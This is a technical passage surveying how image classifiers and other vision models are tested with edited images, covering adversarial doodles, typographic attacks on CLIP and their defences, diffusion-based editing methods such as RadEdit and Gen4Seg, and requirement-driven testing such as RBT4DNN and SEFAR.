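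The team also tested 16 tools that highlight which parts of an image influenced the network's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger, most did little better than an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only one, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the answer changes, was consistently better.

Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong and a tester in practice has no list of eight options. With only 12 flaws, the ranking of the tools is uncertain. But the low overall scores suggest that failing to find such flaws in a classifier is weak evidence that it has none.

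### Strokes that a person can draw

In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) looked for thin black strokes that change a classifier's answer even when a person copies them by hand. Their program adjusted one or three curves to lower the probability the classifier gave the correct class, while randomly shifting and distorting the curves to imitate careless copying. Once the strokes changed the answer, the program made them as small as it could. Twenty people then copied the successful drawings onto the same pictures.

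The table gives the number of successes out of 400 correctly classified images, from a collection with 101 classes.

| Classifier | Curves | Computer's strokes | Hand-drawn copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer | 1 | 53 | 35 |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer | 3 | 171 | 131 |

People copied by hand only the drawings that had already changed a classifier's answer. Of the 247 three-curve drawings copied for the ResNet-50, 208 (84%) still changed its answer. Copies made for one classifier changed the other's answer on only 17% to 27% of the images the other had originally classified correctly. Most of these failures therefore seem specific to one network, unlike the reliance on backgrounds that many classifiers share.

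Nara and Matsui turned some drawings into rules, such as "three small circles on a helicopter make it an airplane". They show the rules working on a few new pictures but give no success rate, so it is unclear whether these errors are predictable.

Strokes can also remove evidence that a classifier uses. For one picture of a crab, a map of the regions that influenced the ResNet-50 suggested that the strokes had hidden the part the model originally relied on. The model then relied on a leg and classified the picture as an ant. Some drawings damaged the picture so much that it lost its meaning, which makes them unfair tests.

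### Written words

Most recent work on additions concerns text. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues (2021) found that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever was written on the label. This finding also came from interpretability work, a study of CLIP's neurons. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the written name of each class and choosing the closest match. In its training data, a word in a picture is often a good clue to the caption, so learning to read would have helped CLIP during training.

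*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words on real notes. It added two more versions of the photographs, a baseline with the words removed and a copy with the words added digitally. The baseline separates the effect of the word from the difficulty of the object, and the digital copy can show whether simulated notes are a fair substitute for real ones. *Not What You Asked For* reports that the words lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

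A word could have this effect through its meaning or its shape. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) separate the two using pairs of words that mean the same but look different, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Such pairs are useful controls. If "ship" and "shop" had the same effect on a picture of a car, for example, the meaning of "ship" would not explain it.

Several defences change CLIP's internal processing. Its image encoder is usually a transformer that splits the picture into small squares. Components called attention heads pass information from the squares to a class token, which represents the whole picture in the final comparison. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the parts of the network that respond to written text and suppresses them without retraining. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*,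 use unlabelled images to find the heads that mostly carry information about text, then block those heads from passing information from the squares to the class token.

On RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading words, their method raised the average accuracy of five CLIP models from 55.1% to 70.8%. Dyslexify reached 66.1%, and Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned prefix to the class names, reached 63.6%. Their method lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points on average. Another version lowered the largest model's clean accuracy by 2.9 points. Suppressing a head only when it was unusually active reduced that drop to 0.4 points, but made the method slightly less robust on average.

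*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier defence by the same group, reports how often the model names the object and how often it names the written word in each test. For one CLIP model on RTA-100, the defence raised the share of answers naming the object from 53.4% to 76.2% and lowered the share naming the written word from 42.0% to 14.4%. The share naming neither rose from 4.6% to 9.4%.

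This defence helped full vision-language models much less. Liu and colleagues tested it on seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, which answered multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy started between 44% and 70% and rose by less than two percentage points in every model. These models often have no class token, so the team switched off the text-carrying heads completely. That cruder method may explain the small gains, but the misleading text may also reach the language model by other routes.

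A model that ignored all text would pass every written-label test but be unable to read a road sign. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) therefore pairs questions about the same scene, some of which require the model to read the text and some to ignore it. Recent models and existing defences failed to balance the two. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) lets the user tell the image encoder in words what to attend to. Instructing the encoder to ignore text made it more robust to a wrong class name printed in the middle of ImageNet pictures.

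### Scoring an image with two objects

If a tester pastes a goose into a photograph of a cat, "goose" is less clearly a wrong answer than if the tester only adds the word "goose", because the picture now shows a goose. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a tester who keeps the label "cat" will count "goose" as an error, which is hard to justify when a goose takes up a sixth of the picture.

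The softmax adds to the problem because its probabilities must sum to one. Suppose an image of an envelope scores 7.0 for "envelope" and 3.0 for "cat", and no other class comes close. The probability of "envelope" is then 98%. If the tester pastes in a cat that raises the "cat" score to 8.0, the probability of "envelope" falls to 27%, even though the "envelope" score hasn't changed. Because the network can give only one answer, it now labels the image "cat".

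A multi-label classifier avoids this by making a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. After the edit, it should still report the envelope, also report the cat, and not report a carton. A tester with only a single-answer classifier can approximate this by accepting any object that is really in the picture, or can instead ask people which object is the subject and accept only that one.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a tester pastes cats into 100 pictures of envelopes, and several people judge the subject of each edited picture.

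| Subject, according to people | Answer "envelope" | Answer "cat" | Answer "carton" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 50 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Cat | 4 | 13 | 3 | 20 |
| No agreement | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

For the same classifier and images, the error rate is 40% if "envelope" is the only correct answer and 15% if either object is acceptable. If the classifier must name the subject, and the tester drops the ten pictures on which people disagree, the error rate is 30% (27 errors in 90 pictures).

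The third answer, "carton", makes copy/paste tests persuasive because it is wrong under every rule. Someone still has to check that the pasted image contains no carton. Sivakumar and colleagues found hot-air balloons very difficult for classifiers, but "balloon" is also an ImageNet class, so some of the lost accuracy may come from models that correctly named the balloon.

Accepting any object in the image as a correct answer is reasonable for photo search, where a picture of a cat on an envelope should appear in searches for either "cat" or "envelope". It is too lenient for a driving system that reports a dog and misses the person walking it. A test of that system should check whether it still reports the person, whatever else it names. Requiring the main subject as the answer suits a catalogue with one product per photograph, but people may disagree about what the subject is, and a large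 patch in the middle of the picture can change it.

Testers also need a rule for when text counts as evidence of what a picture shows. A note reading "goose" is irrelevant to what animal a cat is, but a label reading "salt" may be the best evidence of what is in a jar of white crystals. The tester has to decide whether the text in each picture counts before seeing the classifier's answers, because choosing the rule afterwards could make the error rate on the same 100 pictures either 15% or 40%.

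## How edited test images are made

Pasting a traffic light into a photograph changes only the pixels the light covers. To change a car's color or make a dry street look wet, an editing method has to redraw part of the photograph, and it may change more than the tester wanted. If the classifier's answer then changes, it is hard to tell which change was responsible, so preserving the rest of the photograph is as important as making the intended edit.

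### Pasting, rendering and regenerating

Cut-and-paste editing uses a mask, which marks an object's pixels, to cut the object out and place it somewhere else. The object keeps its appearance, but its lighting may not match the new scene and its outline may show a seam.

Moving an object within its own photograph also leaves a hole. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to fill only the part of the hole that the moved object doesn't cover. An earlier tool, from the ImageNet-E test set, erased the object completely, redrew the background and pasted the object back. The team compared edited images from both tools with the original photographs, using a score for detecting unusual images. The new method's scores overlapped with those of the originals by 92% to 93%, compared with 83% to 84%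 for the older tool.

3D rendering computes a picture from a model of the scene's objects, surfaces and lights. The tester can change one setting, such as the density of the fog, and keep the rest the same. The scene model also records where each object is, so the program can produce correct labels. But someone has to build the scene, and the result may look artificial. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes unrealistic lighting and faulty textures in earlier work with game engines. Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, two newer ways of representing a 3D scene, produce more realistic images. However, they store shape, lighting and texture together, which makes it hard to change only one.

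Some image generators turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Similar codes give similar pictures, so a tester can look for a direction of change in the code that adds glasses to faces, for example. To edit a photograph, the tester uses a program to convert it into a code, which loses some detail, and then moves the code in that direction. Anything else that varies along that direction changes too.

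A tester can also write a caption for the photograph, change one phrase and generate a new picture from the edited caption, as some caption-driven test suites do. This preserves only what the caption mentions, and even that imperfectly. The new picture therefore shows a different scene, and the classifier's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edited phrase. Diffusion editing avoids much of this problem by starting from the photograph itself.

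### Diffusion editing step by step

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to images and the model learns to predict that noise. In the notation of Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, slightly simplified, the noisy image at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When aₜ is 0.64, the program multiplies the image by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. When aₜ is 0.04, it multiplies the image by 0.2 and the noise by 0.98, which leaves little of the image visible.

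To make an edit, the program adds noise to the seed image and then removes it step by step with a new prompt. At each step, the model takes the noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise e. This gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · e) / √aₜ

The program mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before to get the image for the next step, and repeats this until no noise remains.

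Most editors also amplify the effect of the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the noise once without the prompt (e₀) and once with it (e₁), and the program exaggerates the difference:

e = e₀ + w · (e₁ − e₀)

If the predictions for one value are 0.20 and 0.22, a weight w of 15 gives 0.50. A high weight makes the edit more visible but also exaggerates anything else the model associates with the prompt.

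SDEdit, the simplest form of diffusion editing, only partly replaces the original image with noise before it starts removing the noise. The strength setting controls how much noise it adds. At low strength, a request for snow may produce only a pale road, because the noisy image still contains most of the original. At high strength, the snow is convincing, but the buildings and cars may change too. No setting is right for every edit, because recolouring a car requires a smaller change than replacing it with a lorry.

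Inversion keeps more of the original photograph by choosing the noise to fit it. One version, DDIM inversion, runs a deterministic denoising process in reverse to find the noise that would lead back to the photograph. The match is only approximate, and objects unrelated to the edit can still change shape or move.

Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative called DDPM inversion. It makes a separate noisy copy of the photograph for each step and records the correction needed to get from each copy to the next. Replaying the corrections with the original prompt reproduces the photograph. Replaying them with a new prompt edits the photograph and preserves its structure better than DDIM inversion does.

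### Controlling where the edit happens

A prompt specifies the change but gives only loose control over where it happens. The model's cross-attention maps show how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the image. Prompt-to-Prompt, the technique used for the huskies-to-schnauzers edit in *LANCE*, reuses the original image's maps when a word changes, so the new object appears in roughly the same place as the old one. Related methods copy some of the model's other internal features from the original. But the maps are imprecise, and Yin and colleagues found that recolouring an object also slightly changed the background.

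Masked inpainting prevents this by adding noise only inside a mask and keeping the rest of the picture fixed. However, the model repaints the object from scratch, so a request for a green car may produce a different car. Yin and colleagues measured how much the edited object differed from the original using LPIPS, a scale of perceived difference. After colour edits, two mask-based methods scored 0.37 and 0.38, Prompt-to-Prompt scored 0.27 and the team's own method scored 0.11. An editor that changed nothing would get the best score, so a second check is needed to confirm that the colour changed.

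Instruction-following editors take the seed image and a command such as "make the car green". InstructPix2Pix, an early example, was trained on examples that each contained a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Like other diffusion models, it is trained to minimise the squared error in the predicted noise, but it also takes the original picture and the instruction as inputs.

These editors are easy to use, but the user doesn't choose which parts of the image they redraw. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) shows Qwen-Image-Edit changing a fox and a woman's appearance when the instructions were about something else. *DLEBench* (2026) distinguishes between editors that work from the original image and those that regenerate the whole scene.

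Automatic checks for unwanted changes also have limits. *GEditBench v2* (2026) has a model choose which of two edited images better preserves the areas that the instruction didn't ask to change, but the chosen image may still contain unwanted changes. *PreserveReward* (2026) warns that models trained to score consistency can miss subtle unwanted changes.

### RadEdit: separating disease from treatment

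Chest X-rays are difficult to edit because signs of disease and treatment often appear together. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In one collection of X-rays, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier can rely on the drain instead of signs of the pneumothorax itself.

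To test whether a classifier relied on drains to detect pneumothorax, Pérez-García and colleagues needed X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. A diffusion model trained on X-rays learns the same association between the two as the classifier. When the team used *LANCE*'s unmasked method with the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", the diffusion model removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. A classifier that relied on the drain would have correctly predicted "no pneumothorax" for the edited image, so the test would not have detected that reliance.

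Their own method, RadEdit, uses an edit mask over the pneumothorax and a keep mask over the drain. It starts with DDPM inversion, which stores a noisy copy of the original for each step. Each denoising step then has three parts:

1. Predict the noise with and without the prompt. Apply guidance with a weight of 15 inside the edit mask, and use the prediction without the prompt everywhere else.
2. Compute the slightly cleaner image.
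3. Replace the area inside the keep mask with the stored copy of the original for that step.

The area outside both masks can change to fit the edit, which avoids visible seams. DiffEdit, an earlier method, keeps everything outside a single mask unchanged and can leave sharp edges. It also generates its own mask from the prompts. These masks often included the drain, and their overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax was only 18.4 on the Dice scale, where 100 is a perfect match.

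RadEdit's masks can only separate features that are in different places. Where the two masks overlap, the keep mask takes precedence, so some signs of disease may remain.

The team also tested COVID-19 classifiers. In the biased training set, all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negatives from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the source from details such as the markers that show left and right. RadEdit removed the signs of COVID-19 from positive images and left everything outside the edited area unchanged. For each disease, the table compares a classifier trained on biased data with one whose training made the shortcut less useful.

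| Disease | Training | Accuracy on original test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Drains nearly always accompany the disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Different data; also learned to outline drains and disease | 93.7% | 81.7% |

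The biased COVID-19 classifier reported the disease in 94.5% of the edited images, although the correct answer for every one was "no disease". If flaws in the editing had caused these errors, the better-trained classifiers should have made them too. This difference between the classifiers is good evidence that the shortcuts were the main cause.

The size of the effect is less certain. The original test sets contain both positive and negative images, so the two accuracy columns are not quite comparable. The better-trained pneumothorax classifier also lost 12 points. The team thinks this is because it still relies mildly on drains, but traces of disease that the editor failed to remove could also explain the drop. Even so, editing gave the team more than 600 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, while the real test set had only 16.

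RadEdit can also add objects to an X-ray. When it added pacemakers to X-rays of healthy chests, the Dice score of a model that outlines the lungs fell from 97.4 to 85.0. The score of a model trained on more varied patients fell from 95.5 to 87.3.

These tests reuse the original lung outline as the correct answer, so an editor that moves the edge of the lung creates errors that do not come from the model. To measure this, the team added fluid to the lungs with several editing methods and tested the model trained on varied patients. It scored 93.9 on RadEdit's images, 86.2 when RadEdit used DDIM inversion instead, and 78.9 on images from *LANCE*'s method. Both the masks and the choice of inversion mattered. The team could not test the effect of an enlarged heart because it would change the correct lung outline.

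### Gen4Seg: keeping the outlines of objects

Yin and colleagues apply the same principle to ordinary photographs with Gen4Seg, a system for testing segmentation models. Labelling every pixel by hand is slow, so Gen4Seg is designed to change an object's colour or material without changing its outline, so that the original labels still apply.

In Gen4Seg, a vision-language model describes a photograph and a language model changes one attribute in the description. Gen4Seg then inverts the photograph into noise and runs two denoising processes side by side, one to reconstruct the original and one to make the edit. During part of the process, it copies internal features from the reconstruction into the edit to preserve the layout. ControlNet, an add-on that steers a diffusion model with a map, helps keep objects within their labelled outlines.

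For edits to a single object, Gen4Seg also tries to minimise

L = (1 − S)²

S is the share of the model's attention that goes to the words describing the edit, averaged over all points inside the object's mask. L falls as S rises, from 0.36 when S is 0.4 to 0.01 when S is 0.9. At each step, the program adjusts the noisy image to lower L, then restores everything outside the mask from the original. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024) had warned in *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* that restoring the background alone leaves flaws around the object's edge.

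The team measured the effect of each part. With none of them, a measure of unwanted structural change was 0.052, and CLIP scored 59% of edited images as closer to the new description than to the old one. Restoring the background cut the structural change to 0.010 but raised the CLIP figure only to 63%. Adding the attention objective brought the figures to 0.007 and 70%, and adding ControlNet brought them to 0.005 and 74%. Restoring the background did the most to preserve the original image, and the attention objective mainly made the edits more successful.

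The table shows the average scores of 13 segmentation models on two sets of edited photographs. The score is the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes, and 100 is perfect.

| Images | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstructed with no edit | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Colour changed | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Material changed | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather changed | 79.6 | 37.5 |
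| Style changed | 76.2 | 35.6 |

The null edit in the second row lowered the scores by only about one point. Yin and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to changes of material, which is true on Pascal-EA, but on COCO-EA changes of weather and style lowered the average more. In a separate test on Pascal images, shrinking or moving the object lowered the average by only 1.5 to 3.3 points.

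The large drop for material is hard to interpret. Changing an object's material to wood can also turn it brown, because the diffusion model associates the two. Colour alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since deliberate colour edits caused a drop of less than three points. But the null edit does not test whether the material edits made some objects unrecognisable.

The team removed poor images by hand and excluded people and animals facing the camera because the editor often distorted their faces. They then used a second segmentation model to filter individual pixels, dropping any pixel on which that model's error was more than twice, or less than half, the usual level for the class. This removes editing flaws but may also remove real failures, since a difficult but valid edit also raises the error.

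### Changing the weather but keeping the cars

With 3D rendering, a tester can change the weather in a street scene without changing the cars. The tester changes the weather setting, and the program recalculates the shadows and reflections but leaves every car's position and paint the same.

The disadvantage is lower realism, which Yin and colleagues measured with FID, a statistical distance from a collection of real photographs. Lower scores mean more realistic images. Foggy scenes from the simulator-based SHIFT dataset scored 273, real photographs with computed fog scored 164, and Gen4Seg's foggy images scored 137. The team describes the comparison photographs as taken in normal weather, so an editor could in principle score well by adding very little fog. That is unlikely here, because CLIP matched 99.9% of Gen4Seg's images more closely to the description of fog than to the original description.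 For night scenes, Gen4Seg scored 187, worse than the 154 scored by an older style-transfer method.

With diffusion editing, the result depends on whether "keep the cars" means keeping their appearance or just their outlines. A keep mask like RadEdit's would preserve the cars almost exactly, but it could leave dry, sunlit cars in a snowstorm. Gen4Seg edits the whole picture and uses the labelled outlines to hold the cars in place, so their lighting can change with the weather. The outlines don't determine a car's colour, which depends on the features copied from the original photograph. GenVal, another diffusion method, uses only a map of the scene and a text prompt, and it changed the layout of the street in the examples Yin and colleagues show.

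An instruction-following editor needs only a one-sentence prompt, but the edited image may not match all of it. Panev and colleagues used Google's Imagen 3 to edit aerial images for tests of vehicle detectors, with prompts to preserve everything else. In one image, changing the weather from cloudy to sunny also changed the cars' positions and colours. In another, a request to change sunny weather to cloudy had no visible effect. The editor also failed to remove some vehicles, especially small ones, and sometimes mixed a view from above with a view from the side. The team shows examples but does not report how often these failures happened.

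The team used editing to even out the mix of attributes across the whole set. This worked for scene type, season and the presence of vehicles, but the unevenness in weather nearly doubled, possibly because the model could not produce some combinations. The team labelled the vehicles after editing, so a moved car did not make a label wrong. But in a test that compares answers before and after an edit, a moved car would make it unclear why an answer changed.

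### Choosing an editor in 2026

| Method | What the tester controls | Realism | Main cost | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste | Exact object, size and position | Real pixels, but light may not match | Object masks | Seams, missing shadows |
| 3D rendering | Every setting in the scene | Often artificial | Building the scene | Answers affected by the rendered look |
| Latent-space movement | A direction in the generator's code | Depends on the generator | Training a generator and finding the direction | Related attributes change together |
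| Diffusion editing with masks | Region and prompt | High on familiar types of image | Masks, and sometimes a specialised model | Flaws at edges, linked changes inside the mask |
| Instruction-following editor | A sentence, sometimes a marked region | High | A few cents or less per image | Changes elsewhere, or no edit at all |
| Regeneration from a caption | The wording of the caption | High | Similar to an instruction-following editor | A different scene |

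Current commercial editors combine instructions with masks. FLUX 3.1 Image, released in December 2026, can limit an edit to selected pixels. AlternativeTo's *FLUX 3.1 Image adds 3-second generation and mask editing* (2026) gives a price of $0.015 or $0.030 per one-megapixel image, depending on quality, so 10,000 edited images would cost $150 to $300. Making them one at a time would take a little over eight hours at the three seconds per image given in Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

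OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 also lets the user mark the region to change, according to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026). Its faster version can produce a low-quality image in six seconds, as OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports.

Black Forest Labs describes its edits as "pixel-perfect". A tester can check this by subtracting the seed image from the edited one outside the mask. A mask cannot prevent linked changes inside it, such as wood turning brown, and it helps little with weather edits, which affect the whole picture. General-purpose editors may be unsuitable for specialised images. Pérez-García and colleagues trained their own diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays.

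A company can update or withdraw a closed editor, which makes a test hard to repeat. Panev and colleagues acknowledge this problem but chose Imagen 3 because the open models they tried, versions of Stable Diffusion, often got the perspective or scale of aerial images wrong. Newer open models may do better. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduced a downloadable 5.6-billion-parameter editor that can confine edits to a box. A tester can keep a copy of the model and record the prompt, settings and random seed so that others can repeat the edits. With a closed editor, the tester should at least keep every edited image.

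## Testing a planned set of attributes

An editor can change almost anything in a photograph, so a tester must choose which changes to try. In a planned test, the tester first writes down what the model must do and which attributes should not affect it, then makes images to test each attribute. Any failure then violates a stated requirement, and the tester also has a record of which attributes caused no failures.

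The list of attributes to test can be very short. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changed only the type of scanner or the patient's recorded sex in chest X-rays. They then compared each classifier's change in performance on these edited images with its change on real images from the other scanner or sex. For scanners, the correlation between these changes was 0.93 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.30 for the best of the usual edits to brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur.

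Longer lists soon become unmanageable. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) lists four kinds of weather, seven locations, two times of day, eight coat colours and three viewpoints for pictures of dogs. These make 4 × 7 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 1,344 combinations, before the tester removes impossible ones such as snow falling inside a house. A sixth attribute with five values would raise the total to 6,720.

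### From a written requirement to test images

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder and colleagues start from if-then requirements and generate images that meet the precondition. They wrote 23 requirements for four image datasets: handwritten digits, faces, driving scenes and ImageNet. Each precondition combines terms from a fixed glossary, and each term is true or false of an image. For example, "within 10 metres" is true if a vehicle is less than 4 metres away, between 4 and 7, or between 7 and 10.

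A program first labels the training images with these terms. For driving scenes, it reads the labels from a scene graph, which records where each object is relative to the car. For faces and ImageNet pictures, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each term. The program then selects the images that meet the precondition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, an open image generator. The fine-tuned generator makes 1,000 new images, and the program checks whether the network's output on each one meets the postcondition.

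Without this extra training, Flux produced driving scenes with cars facing the wrong way and a camera that moved up and down. Each requirement needed its own generator, which took 50 to 85 minutes on average to fine-tune. When the team trained one generator for several digit requirements, its images met the preconditions less often.

Across 19 requirements, automatic classifiers classified 91.9% of the images as meeting their precondition, although the average for driving was only 82.3%. The tests revealed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. The team then inspected 30 failing images by hand for each of the ten cases with pass rates below 90%.

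This inspection mattered most for a rule labelled S3, which says that the car must accelerate when its lane has a green light and no vehicle is within ten metres ahead. About 11% of the tests failed, but all 30 of the inspected failures showed a vehicle within ten metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The team suspected that the generator had not learned the distance, so they retrained it without images that showed a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and its image also did not meet the rule's conditions.

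The team reports that false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all tests for every requirement they inspected. The share of failures that were false alarms can be much higher, and for the green-light rule it was 100% of the failures in the sample.

A failure can also expose a badly written requirement. Another rule requires the car to slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane, and the network broke it very often. The inspected images showed red lights, but far down the road. The team suggests adding a distance limit, such as 25 metres, to the rule.

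On ImageNet, three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. The insect requirement had the lowest pass rate, and all three classifiers shared 36.3% of its failures. The most frequent wrong answers on those shared failures were "cardoon" and "daisy", both showy flowers, and one of the images showed a moth on a daisy. The classifier may have named something that was in the image, as with a pasted goose.

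These tests can show that a network breaks a requirement, but not which attribute is responsible. When the team compared faces on which an eyeglasses classifier passed and failed, they suspected that the person's sex affected the results, but they could not confirm this because the generated faces differed in many other ways.

### Attribute trees and repeated editing

SEFAR looks for the responsible attribute by editing images that the network already handles correctly. A domain expert first arranges the attributes in trees, with broad ones at the root and specific ones below. Mozumder and colleagues used rules like these for driving:

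- VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
- Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
- Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

"Or" means any number of the items in brackets may apply, and "xor" means at most one may. A vehicle can have both a type and a colour, but it can't be both a truck and a bus. The underscore stands for attributes the expert did not list.

SEFAR then works in rounds:

1. Choose the attributes to edit, starting with the roots.
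2. Ask Qwen-Image-Edit, an open instruction-following editor, to change one attribute of a seed image and keep everything else. Repeat this ten times for each seed and attribute.
3. Run the network on the edited images and keep each pair in which the edited image breaks the rule.
4. Ask a vision-language model what changed between the two images in each pair. It looks first for the attributes one level down the tree, then for changes that the tree doesn't list.
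5. Convert each description into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar descriptions. "Blue" and "Dark Blue" end up in the same group.
6. Use the largest groups to choose the next attributes. Drop attributes that caused no failures, give low priority to those that caused few, and go further down the tree for the rest.

The process stops at the bottom of the trees or at a limit set by the tester. In the driving example, the first round replaced the whole vehicle ahead, and the failures suggested that its colour and type mattered. Editing only the colour then suggested that green, blue and teal were linked to failures, although teal was not in the expert's tree.

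An attribute may be common among failures simply because the editor often produces it, so the grouping step can mislead. In one example, the "blue" group covered 69% of the image pairs, but when SEFAR deliberately made vehicles blue, far fewer tests failed than when it made them green. The editor may have produced blue more often when the prompt didn't specify a colour. The size of a group is therefore only a reason to test an attribute, and the evidence comes from the failure rate in the next round.

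### Results from three vision models

Besides the driving network, the team tested an object detector for an experimental NASA rover and a segmentation model that marks out large rocks on Mars. None of the three is an image classifier, so the program checks a steering angle, a detected object or a marked region instead of a class. The editing works the same way for all three.

Each attribute had 1,000 tests, from ten edits of each of 100 seed images. Automatic checks found that the precondition still held in 93.4% of the edited images: 91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the rover and 99.7% for Mars.

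On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. The team started with 12 combinations of a requirement and a tree, but dropped five because editing the root attribute caused no failures. The average therefore mainly reflects cases where the models had already shown a weakness.

The table gives the failure rates that the team reports for individual attributes.

| Requirement | Edit | Tests failed |
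|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 m ahead in the same lane | Vehicle made green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle made blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle changed to a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle changed to a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light with no vehicle within 10 m ahead | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left in the leftmost lane outside an intersection | Whole background | 90.3% |
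| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Do not steer left when a vehicle is within 7 m in the lane to the left | Whole background | 85.6% |
| Mark large rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

Combining two harmful edits did not always increase failures. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general. Perhaps trucks lowered the network's acceleration and partly offset the effect of the colour, or the editor painted trucks a different green. The failure rates alone can't separate these explanations, but the network's acceleration on each image could.

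There is only weak evidence that lighting and the traffic-light pole interact, although they look like a clearer case of two changes reinforcing each other and the team describes them that way. If each edit caused failures independently, the car would pass both with a probability of 0.709 × 0.733 = 0.52, and 48% of the tests would fail. The observed failure rate of 51.3% is only slightly higher.

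The rule applies only outside intersections, and adding the pole could also break that precondition. A pole ahead of the car does not by itself put the car in an intersection, but traffic lights usually stand at intersections, so an editor that adds a pole might also redraw the road around it.

The failure rates above 85% for whole backgrounds probably have more than one cause. Editing only the natural or only the man-made parts of the background caused far fewer failures, so the general instruction may have led the editor to redraw more of the scene. The steering rules also have no tolerance for small errors. SEFAR takes its driving rules from *RBT4DNN*, which defines "not steer to the right" as a steering value on the permitted side of zero. A car going straight has a steering value close to zero, so a tiny change can break the rule without changing the car's path much.

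SEFAR has no null edit, but its background edits partly substitute for one. They caused no failures for four of the seven driving rules, so the editor's effect on the image was not enough to break every rule.

### Checking the green-light failures

The green-light rule gave only false alarms in the inspected *RBT4DNN* images, so its high failure rate under SEFAR needs a closer look. After edits to the whole background, the network passed 36.3% of the tests. According to the automatic check, the precondition held in 84.3% of the images.

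In 1,000 tests, that means 637 failures and 157 invalid images. If all the invalid images are among the failures, 637 − 157 = 480 failures are on valid images, or 48% of all tests. If none are, the figure is 63.7%. Among valid images alone, the failure rate is between 57% and 76%.

This lower bound holds only if the automatic check is right. The check uses one classifier for each term in the precondition. These classifiers have an average accuracy of 94.5%, and several have to be right at once. When the team looked at images the check had rejected, they concluded that the precondition still held, so the true share of valid images may be higher than 84.3%.

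But they also mention that the green light was not always clearly visible in the seed images. If people can't see the light, a driving network's failure to accelerate is weak evidence of a fault. The seeds also came from the *RBT4DNN* generators, which had trouble with the ten-metre distance in this rule. The 48% figure would be more convincing if people had checked a random sample of the failing images together with their seeds.

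### Choosing combinations to test

SEFAR tests a combination of attributes only after an earlier round has pointed to them, so it could miss failures in which no single change has much effect. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues plan the combinations from the start in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023). Their method, PromptAttack, begins with an operational design domain, the written set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. It fills in a sentence with values from those conditions and uses an image generator to produce matching pictures.

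To limit the number of sentences, they use combinatorial testing. Suppose a car can be red or blue, the weather sunny or snowy, and the view from the front or rear. There are eight combinations, but these four include every possible pair of values:

| Colour | Weather | View |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sunny | Front |
| Red | Snowy | Rear |
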